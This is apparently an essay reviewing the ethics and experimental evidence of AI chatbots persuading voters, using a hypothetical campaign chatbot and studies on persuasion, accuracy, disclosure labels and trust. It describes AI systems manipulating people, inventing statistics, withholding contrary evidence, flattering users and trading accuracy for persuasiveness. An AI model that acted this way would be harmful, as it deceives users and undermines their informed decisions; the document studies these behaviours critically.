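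They mention several ways of making "intent" precise. Under one, from criminal law, a system intends a result if it could have done something else, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Another is to check whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions start to have different effects. To test the campaign's chatbot this way, one could tell it that a certain voter hates compliments. If it stopped flattering her and looked for something else that worked, the flattery would look like part of a plan.

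If the definition of manipulation leaves out intent, it includes accidents. A system that tries things at random during training might once do something covert and harmful that happens to raise its reward, and Carroll and colleagues think it odd to call this manipulation. But including intent raises another problem, because nobody agrees on how to measure it or how much of it is enough.

One view is that influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. If a person is aware of the influence and assents to it, the system is persuading her, and if she is aware but doesn't assent, it is coercing her. Guilt trips are a problem for this view, as they are for the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Someone being guilt-tripped usually knows what is happening and doesn't agree to it, but she isn't being coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) mentions guilt trips for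 this reason, and treats covertness as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation.

Harm is the hardest criterion to apply to a vote. Whether the resident is worse off for voting yes depends on whether the charge is a good policy, which is what the two campaigns disagree about. Researchers have proposed comparing how people change when they use the system with how they would have changed without it, but Carroll and colleagues reply that this only hides the value judgement. Even if the resident would have drifted towards yes or no on her own, it isn't obvious that this drift should be the standard.

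By these criteria the balanced conversation is not manipulation, since it is neither covert nor clearly harmful. The selective conversation probably is. Carroll and colleagues note that people can manipulate others with true statements, as when someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane tells him about recent crashes. The flattering conversation is probably manipulation too, if the flattery was part of a pattern and left her worse off.

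| Account | Requires a mind? | Balanced | Selective | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | In the fuller version | No | Probably | Yes, because of the false figure |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bypassing reason, and existing partly for that effect | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Semi-ideal conditions | No | No | Yes | Only if she would vote no with full information |
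| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | No | No | Probably | Probably |

Most of these accounts let us call a chatbot manipulative without deciding whether it has a mind, so a lack of intentions is a weak defence. The accounts differ on almost everything else, and some philosophers think no definition will ever cover all cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen views manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees, and Anne Barnhill advises finding the feature that prompted the charge and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. Following Barnhill's advice, the resident can object to an invented figure, to seven missing studies, or to a system that would have told her anything, without needing a theory of manipulation.

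### Giving good reasons and still doing wrong

Even if the balanced conversation isn't manipulation, it may still be objectionable. Mitchell and Douglas argue that rational persuasion, which changes a person's attitude only through reasons she recognises, can be *pro tanto* wrong. This means that something counts morally against it, though other considerations may outweigh that. They list the features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong and argue that some cases of rational persuasion share them.

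The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering another person rational arguments about a decision that is entirely hers to make, after she has made it clear that they are unwelcome. This doesn't seem to be manipulation, but it is too much influence. Suppose the resident writes that she has heard enough and wants to think, and the chatbot sends another sound argument the next morning and another at lunchtime. She is entitled to be annoyed even if every message contains only good reasons.

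Mitchell and Douglas think that online settings are especially conducive to such wrongs. One possible reason is that a chatbot, unlike a human canvasser, doesn't get tired or have other doors to knock on.

*Toxic online environments are what makes rational persuasion* (2024), a reply to Mitchell and Douglas, describes someone who meets reasons for and against a healthy diet but can't judge which are stronger, so a minor circumstance decides the matter, such as which side reached her first. If she changes her attitude, the change still counts as rational persuasion under Mitchell and Douglas's definition. In the city, whichever campaign could afford to text voters first would have that advantage, even if its chatbot were completely accurate.

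The selective conversation has a close human counterpart. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She avoids mentioning them because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

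Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and defines it by five conditions:

1. Anna aims to persuade Bob of a thesis.
2. She holds the thesis to be true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of a true piece of evidence or argument that Bob might take to count heavily against it.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention it, because it might mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to hold it back.

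Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob in three ways. Bob agreed to a discussion, but probably not to one in which she decides what he may know. She fails to respect him as someone who can reason, since she replaces his judgement with her own without telling him. And she interferes with his control over his own life, which includes choosing how to learn about things and making up his own mind. Her method also fails Breakey's "sunlight test", because it would stop working if Bob understood it.

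Anna might say that people never have time to mention everything, and Breakey partly agrees. A speaker with five minutes can reasonably use them on the arguments she thinks are best, but in a long or repeated discussion she eventually has time to raise the other evidence. That counts against a chatbot, which can talk as long as the resident likes and loses nothing by mentioning the seven studies.

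A persuader without beliefs cannot meet Breakey's second condition, because it doesn't hold any thesis to be true. An indifferent persuader would meet it only when its assigned side happened to match its view. So the selective conversation may not be rational manipulation in Breakey's exact sense. It may still have wronged the resident, because Breakey says that behaviour which fails one of the five conditions may still be wrong, perhaps for the same reasons. Sincerity was the most excusable thing about Anna, and a source without it withholds evidence that it doesn't even think is misleading.

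### A partner in conversation, and a notice that there isn't one

Some philosophers would object to all three conversations because the resident is talking with something that can't really talk with her. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding together, from using words to get a result. Monti argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents because, although they adapt to what users write, they don't reflect on their own norms and change course as a result.

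If the resident gave the chatbot an excellent argument against the charge, it might concede the point, but its next message would argue for the charge again. The chatbot may change her mind, even though no argument she gives could change what it argues for.

This asymmetry is real, but it isn't unique to chatbots. Barristers don't change sides mid-trial, and a reader can't argue with a campaign leaflet. Requiring every persuader to be open to persuasion would rule out much ordinary campaigning. Unlike a chatbot, though, a human canvasser who hears the same objection at thirty doors may begin to doubt the policy, or at least report the objection to someone who can change the policy.

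Monti also argues that chatbots gradually shape the words people have for thinking about what they need and want, and that this serves ends other than mutual understanding. Monti sees a risk of a new form of domination if a few systems came to supply the terms of public debate. In the city, everyone might come to discuss the scheme as a matter of "pricing road space", and fewer people might think to ask who the streets are for. The argument identifies a danger but doesn't show how far it has gone.

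False beliefs about who one is talking to are a separate problem. Marchegiani (2024) argues in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* that AI systems threaten users' autonomy when they don't disclose that they are AI. If the resident thought that a volunteer called Priya was writing to her, she might keep going out of politeness, mention her daughter's asthma, or take Priya's enthusiasm as a sign that local people liked the charge. In a 2025 article on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in other things, Marchegiani argues that chatbots undermine autonomy through false beliefs.

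An obvious reply is that the campaign's notice told the resident that an AI system writes the messages and who pays for them. So she has no false belief about Priya, and she has a compelling reason to expect one-sided arguments, so Breakey's fifth condition fails. He says himself that people expect politicians and salespeople to present only their own side. A listener who knows this can look elsewhere for the other side's arguments, or stop listening. The notice also helps answer Monti's objection. Nobody complains that a leaflet isn't open to persuasion, and a resident who knows that she is using something like a leaflet that answers questions hasn't been denied a partner she was led to expect.

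This reply is strong against the complaint about missing studies, but it doesn't excuse the invented 82%. An advocate may be partial but may not lie, with or without a notice. The notice can also lose its effect as the conversation goes on. Breakey observes that persuaders do better when they pose as honest brokers, and that rational manipulation remains possible when expectations conflict, as when you buy a car from a salesperson who is also your best friend. If the chatbot follows its notice with "I just want to help you think this through", the resident again has some reason to expect frankness.

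Knowing that a chatbot is a machine also doesn't prevent every false belief about it. The Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025) distinguishes the deception of people who take such systems for friends or therapists from deception by the content they produce. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based* (2026) reports a common worry that human-like cues make chatbots seem caring or competent, which can lead users to form false beliefs and rely on the chatbots too much. Other writers in the review defend such cues as good for users' autonomy and well-being. But a campaign that wants to rely on its notice should at least not have its chatbot tell her it knows how hard her commute must be.

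### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Legislators have had to deal with the same questions about intention and effect. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it when all of the following hold:

- *Technique*: the system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
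- *Distortion*: it does so with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing "their ability to make an informed decision".
- *Decision*: this causes them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken".
- *Harm*: the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

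Because an effect is enough for the second condition, a company can't defend itself just by showing that nobody aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" in the first condition complicates this, because the clause doesn't say whose purpose counts. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which appeared before legislators adopted the law, links the word to intent as Carroll and colleagues use the term, so a system's own planning could count as the purpose. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a system's intention to manipulate can derive from its designer's, and that foreseeable harm might be enough in place of intention, as in negligence law. It acknowledges that this is more complicated when a system acts independently of its makers.

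If the city were in the EU, the balanced conversation would clearly be lawful under this clause, since it left the resident better able to decide. The flattering conversation used a deceptive technique, but a court would have to decide whether the technique was purposeful when the vendor had rewarded only the result. The court would face the same question about the selective conversation, and would also have to decide whether leaving out studies is deceptive when the resident knows that a campaign is speaking. Even if she won on both points, she would have to show significant harm, and one vote for a congestion charge probably wouldn't qualify. A chatbot that talked a patient out of an urgent operation would be a much clearer case of significant harm.

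## What changes people's minds when a machine argues with them

Whether a chatbot has impaired someone's ability to decide depends partly on its effects, and researchers have measured the effects of chatbots on opinion many times. In most of these experiments, researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some people to a chatbot that argues for the statement, and the rest to a chat about something harmless, such as whether cats make better companions than dogs. Then they ask everyone again. If average agreement with a congestion charge ends up at 53 in the first group and 40 in the second, the chatbot's effect is 13 points.

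### How far people move

Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average effect of about 13 points in the British experiments where AI converted 48% of opponents. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system. To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament that picked out the most talented of 1,154 members of the public. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers and 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

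| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They gained about one point, which could easily be chance.

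The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to similar lengths and delays. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Its lead therefore seems to come from how much it can write, and the experiments give no sign that it has any other special power to persuade. This doesn't help the resident much, since no campaign has a reason to slow its chatbot down. But a canvasser on her doorstep can talk much faster than he can type, so the AI's lead over him might be smaller.

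Months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied to the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

People may change their answers more easily in a survey, where they have nothing to lose, than when something is at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people and had most of them take a ten-question quiz that paid small sums for correct answers. Each question had two possible answers, and a persuader argued for one of them, whether right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers were still persuaded despite the payments for correct answers. They chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model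 from 2024, and 59.9% of the time when it was a person, although Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, did not do significantly better overall than the human persuaders in the first study.

### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion helps a political campaign only if the person acts on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

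The conversations that changed opinions most did not reliably collect the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, combining five models with three kinds of conversation. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was significantly different from zero. But with only 15 versions, the first result is still compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5 in either direction. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to explain. The results show that a researcher can't assume that the best method of changing opinions is also the best way to get people to act, though they don't show that opinion and action are unrelated in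 any one person.

One fairly clear difference was that instructing the chatbot to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies for getting people to sign the petition. Its effect on signing was 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the chatbot combine all the techniques. Opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the distinction in politics between persuading people and mobilising them.

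The effect on donations, like the effect on opinions, was large at first but did not last. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

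The resident opposed the charge at first, so a conversation full of information could well change her opinion of it. Getting her to vote may take something else. None of these researchers observed how anyone voted, and signing a petition or giving up a few pence is a smaller commitment than accepting a fee to be paid every working day.

### Knowing that a machine is arguing

People might be persuaded by a chatbot because they think of machines as neutral and well informed. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to explain the result of their 2024 experiment. In that experiment, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 then argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not significantly recovered two months later. But the participants had expected to talk to a neutral AI system, so they may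 have been deferring to it.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025) tested whether it matters that the persuader is a machine by leading some people to think they were talking to a human expert. Costello and colleagues report that these conversations reduced belief about as much as those in which people knew they were talking to an AI. If anything, being seen as a machine may be a handicap. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026) conclude that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite seeming to be AI, not because of it.

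Labelling a written message as AI-generated makes little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed people messages about public policies that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or unlabelled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their attitudes, on how accurate they thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

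The same holds for moral advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in Britain six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the advice was no more persuasive under his name.

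In a second study with 490 people, Landes and colleagues first made an AI adviser look incompetent. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plants. People rated this adviser much less trustworthy than a sensible version, but its next piece of advice, which the researchers had written in advance with GPT-4o, changed their views about as much as the sensible version's did.

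So knowing that a machine is talking changes little. Knowing what the machine is trying to do could matter more, but the evidence is mixed. In one version of their experiment, Costello and colleagues warned people that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. That difference could be chance, but the experiment could only reliably detect differences of at least six or seven points, so the warning might have reduced the effect by a third without the experiment detecting it. When the team pooled three experiments, the effect grew by about two points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI, though it was still nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust.

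*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to persuade people of economists' consensus view on a question they had got wrong. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

The notice in the resident's first message contains both kinds of information, since it states that an AI system writes the replies and that a campaign is paying. The first fact will probably make little difference to her, which is appropriate for the argument about road space. The second is more like the information about bias, and it is the one that should make her less confident in figures she can't check. The notice therefore has some chance of working, but the words "AI-generated" would not be enough on their own.

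### Whether the reasons do the work

If the speaker's identity matters so little, the chatbot's persuasiveness may come from what it writes. Costello and colleagues tested this by removing one feature of the debunking conversation at a time. The 1,290 participants in their first experiment were on average 82% confident in their chosen conspiracy theory at the start.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
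|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| The AI uses no evidence or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. In it, the AI still told people the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think about the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made about 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. In a second experiment with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's evidence had about four-fifths of the effect of a full conversation, so rapport and quick replies can't be essential.

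The researchers point out that the version without facts removed several things at once, including sources and precise details, so it can't show which of them mattered. Even so, it is good evidence that a machine needs more than fluency to persuade people. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian and Polish election experiments, chatbots also became much less persuasive when they couldn't use factual claims.

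Political opinions follow the same pattern in the largest experiments so far. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and sympathetic questions about her experience. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two of the more psychological strategies did worse than the simple instruction. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. The resident may dislike a chatbot that remembers her daughter's asthma, but these results suggest that its figures about traffic would do more to change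 her opinion.

Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the later contest with human persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and lost its lead. But these are associations. Nobody varied the number of claims alone, and conversations with more claims also differ in other ways. Costello and colleagues found that replies half as long, with about a third fewer claims, worked no worse. Perhaps beyond some point, choosing the right fact helps a chatbot persuade more than adding another.

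Landes and colleagues' third study seems to contradict all this. In it, 663 people faced a dilemma, and an AI adviser recommended the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online. It gave a third of them good reasons: the extra money would be useful, and the uncle would probably understand. It gave another third only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the situation, to keep the text about as long. It told the rest that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for too little, and that fortune-telling squirrels approved of the sale.

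The good reasons made no detectable difference. People who read them and people who read only the recommendation both moved towards the selfish option, by about eight points on average on a 100-point scale. People who read the absurd reasons moved about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire, so the result needs replicating. They conclude that people defer to the adviser as long as its advice "seems good enough", and check it only for signs that something is wrong.

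The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if we consider whether the reasons told people anything new. Even the version without reasons repeated that the laptop would fetch $100 more online, which is the main reason to sell it there. Both groups therefore had that fact, and the good reasons only elaborated on it. By contrast, someone who thinks the Moon landing was a hoax because the flag seemed to fly without wind may never have read that the flag had a rod along its top edge, which bears directly on her evidence. The argument about road space gives the resident something new if she had never thought about the delay her car causes for others. If she had, it may move her no more than a plain recommendation would.

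Deference also plays a part in the experiments on facts. The rod in the flag is a reason to doubt the hoax only if the rod was really there, and in a short chat most people have to take the AI's word for it. They might therefore rely on the AI for their premises and on their own reasoning for the conclusion. This account fits both sets of results. If people accept claims that seem good enough, a chatbot that makes more of them will usually persuade more, a recommendation can have some effect by itself, and the claims about squirrels will be rejected. The account also predicts that a plausible falsehood will persuade people about as well as a truth.

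### Whether persuasion follows the truth

The evidence mostly supports that prediction. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used web searches to check the claims in each conversation and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the same was true for the feeling of having learned a lot.

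The Levers experiments give a fuller picture, because the researchers checked 466,769 claims. An AI system did the checking, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- *Instructions*: the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts and evidence, and in 78% under other strategies.
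- *Training*: a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.
- *Selection of replies*: for the open models, the researchers had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies each time. This added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

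When GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which at least 15 were accurate and nine or ten were inaccurate. Under other strategies it made fewer than ten claims, about two of them inaccurate. The fact-based conversations were more persuasive, but they contained many more false claims as well as more true ones, and someone who has to vote next week can't easily tell them apart.

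This doesn't mean that people were persuaded because the claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than the ordinary version. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also gave no advantage across all conditions once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that produces many claims seems to get more of them wrong, and listeners seem to respond to the number of claims.

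The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by nearly five percentage points without making the models less persuasive. In the later contest with human persuaders, some AI systems were more accurate on average than the humans and others were far less accurate. A campaign that cares about accuracy can choose its model and check its output, but its success with voters won't show whether the model is accurate.

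A chatbot's accuracy can also depend on which side it is told to argue. Lin and colleagues fact-checked their election chatbots and found that those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Chatbots on both sides still moved voters toward their candidates. Someone who had found a chatbot reliable would have some reason to trust the same model again, but less if it had since been told to argue the other side.

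In the conspiracy experiments, the AI argued for the truth, so those experiments can't show how much the truth contributed to the result. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that such models can also persuade people of false claims. The quiz by Liu and colleagues allows a direct comparison, because each question had a right answer and the researchers randomly assigned whether the persuader argued for it.

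| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the truth | Correct answers when it argued for the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude had no visible advantage when it was assigned the right answer to argue for. Quiz takers working alone had odds of about 2.4 to 1 of being right. Claude roughly doubled those odds, to about 4.7 to 1, when it argued for the right answer, and roughly halved them, to about 1.2 to 1, when it argued for the wrong one. In percentage points, it raised accuracy by 12 and lowered it by 15, but odds are a fairer comparison because people who are already right 70% of the time have less room to improve than to get worse.

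Averaged over both kinds of question, people who talked with Claude were right about 69% of the time and those who talked with a human about 70%, the same as if they had answered alone. The quiz takers couldn't look anything up and had only a general warning that their partner might not be helpful. Still, as expected of a persuader that is indifferent to the truth and whose side is decided by chance, Claude swayed people a good deal without making them more accurate overall.

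### What an attitude score leaves out

Suppose four residents each move from 40 to 53 in their support for the charge after talking with the chatbot. The first followed the argument about road space and agrees with it. The second accepted an invented figure about a similar city. The third can't remember any particular claim but thinks a policy with so many arguments for it must be sensible. The fourth wants to please whoever is running the survey. On Mitchell and Douglas's definition of rational persuasion, only the first is a clear case, because she alone changed her mind by recognising real reasons, but her score is the same as everyone else's.

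An average could rise by 13 points because everyone moved a little or because a few people moved a long way. In the standard version of the first conspiracy experiment, average belief in the theory fell by 10.9 points, and about one in six of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it.

There is also not always a correct score to compare with. The quiz had right answers, and popular conspiracy theories are mostly false, but how much a resident should support a congestion charge depends partly on her values. A small change may also be less than the evidence justifies. If someone is 80% sure that the Moon landing was a hoax and learns that her main evidence was a mistake, her confidence should perhaps fall by much more than 11 points.

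Asking people why they changed their minds is of limited help. When Costello and colleagues asked, those who had become less confident overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic, but people may name whatever reason seems respectable. In Landes and colleagues' third study, participants rated the adviser that gave good reasons as more trustworthy than the one that gave none and said they would be more willing to follow its advice, but it had not moved them any further than the other adviser had. Reports of learning are no more reliable, because inaccurate claims were as effective as accurate ones at making people feel they had learned something.

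The best evidence about rationality therefore comes from experiments that change the reasons and keep the rest of the conversation similar. Removing the facts and arguments eliminated most of the effect on conspiracy beliefs, which is hard to explain if people were only obeying a machine, so at least some of them were responding to what they read. For moral advice, there was no detectable difference in effect between giving good reasons and giving none, which suggests that people were not responding to the reasons. This is weaker evidence, though, because the main reason was visible in both versions.

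People's indifference to accuracy doesn't necessarily show that they are irrational, since someone who can't check a claim may reasonably accept a false one. But she can be expected to respond to evidence about how reliable the source is. The mild reaction to warnings is therefore more worrying than the failure to spot particular falsehoods, though how much a warning should matter depends on the claim. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave has no need to discount the fact that a rod held it out just because the AI chose to mention it. The rod answers her point, however many other facts the AI left out. If the AI cites three favourable studies, however, its selection does matter, because their weight depends on how many unfavourable ones there are.

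Costello and colleagues suggest that researchers next vary the amount, selection and source of the evidence separately. For campaign chatbots, researchers should start with selection. They could describe the same three studies of congestion charges to two groups, telling one that the studies were picked at random from ten and the other that an advocate picked them from the ten. As in the earlier example, the studies would be much stronger evidence for the first group than for the second. If both groups changed their views by the same amount, they would be responding to reasons, but at least one group would be giving those reasons the wrong weight.

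## How much to trust a machine-generated argument

A voter who gives the chatbot's three hand-picked studies as much weight as three random ones relies on it more than she should, but it isn't obvious that she trusts it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

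Baier says that trusting someone means relying on his goodwill, which matters most when a listener can't check what she hears. A friend who wants the resident to vote wisely has a reason to mention the other seven studies, and to call her back if he finds a mistake in his figures. If the chatbot has no goodwill, she can still rely on it, but only as far as she has evidence that it performs well.

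### Accounts of trust that a machine could satisfy

Other accounts also make trust depend on a relationship between people. McKenna mentions the assurance views of Moran and Hinchman, and the work of Angus Ross, as accounts that don't obviously apply to AI. On such views, the resident could trust the campaign, because it can give her its word, but not its chatbot.

McKenna thinks Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's account of trustworthiness could apply to AI. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they hold that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its function. A heart ought to pump blood, although it knows nothing about blood, and in the same sense a program for diagnosing cancer ought to identify tumours correctly. If it does so dependably, it is trustworthy, whether or not it has a mind. J. Adam Carter replied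 that this works well for diagnostic programs, whose function is to represent something correctly, but he doubted that it extends easily to systems with other functions, because it might count too many of them as untrustworthy.

The campaign's chatbot has one of those other functions if its job is to win votes. It could then do what its function requires while misleading everyone it talked to. So the resident has to ask what she would be trusting it to do. It may be dependable about the hours of the charge, less so about traffic in other cities, and no guide to how she should vote. Simion and Kelp's account allows her to trust a machine, but she still needs to find out how well this one performs. People often judge that by how a speaker comes across.

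### Signs of a reliable speaker

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues use the term *epistemic vigilance* for the checks people apply to the content and source of what they are told. In the theory, as Maynard (2026) describes it in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, listeners look for reasons to doubt a message while they are still taking it in. They consider whether the speaker knows the subject, means well and has been right before. They also notice hesitation and compare the message with what they already know. If they notice no reason for doubt, they provisionally accept the message.

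Maynard's hypothesis is that chatbots can get past these checks without deceiving anyone. Their fluency and helpfulness are real, but they carry less information than the same qualities would in a person, because a chatbot produces them at almost no cost. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals":

- *Fluency*: someone who talks smoothly about road pricing has usually studied it, whereas a language model writes just as smoothly when it makes up a figure.
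- *Confidence*: people tend to hesitate when they are unsure, and a good doctor admits when a question is outside her specialty. Maynard argues that language models don't naturally give such signs.
- *Warmth*: it takes effort to pay close attention to a stranger, so attention is some evidence of goodwill. A chatbot can be patient with every voter in the city at once.
- *Disinterest*: listeners discount what a salesman says because he earns a commission. A chatbot earns none, but that doesn't make it honest.

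Confidence is the least settled item on this list. Developers can train a model to express doubt, and Smolin and Wilder found that highly capable models' stated probabilities predict their decisions. A chatbot's "probably" may therefore be informative, although a campaign could instruct it never to use the word.

The hypothesis is plausible, but Maynard says that nobody has tested it directly. Maynard expects a weaker effect when users know the subject well, compare sources, know that a lot is at stake, learn about the system's mistakes, or have been warned that it may mislead them. The resident knows that a campaign is paying for its chatbot, so the hypothesis fits a general-purpose assistant better. Her own knowledge remains a useful check on either, because smooth writing won't convince her that the road into the centre is empty at eight.

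### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people are vigilant enough to catch an adviser that is wrong every time. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, which were hard enough that people in a trial run got only 47% right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

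In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct, but didn't mention that it had an assigned answer to defend. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

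| Participant's original answer | Adviser | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given with little confidence | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Given with little confidence | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Correct and confident | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Correct and confident | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Confident, correct or not | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
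| Confident, correct or not | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants got feedback, they followed an adviser with a bad record less often, but without feedback its record made no detectable difference. The lead of the always-wrong adviser in the fourth row could easily be chance. Participants followed the machine readily from the first conversation, and became more sceptical only after they saw it make mistakes.

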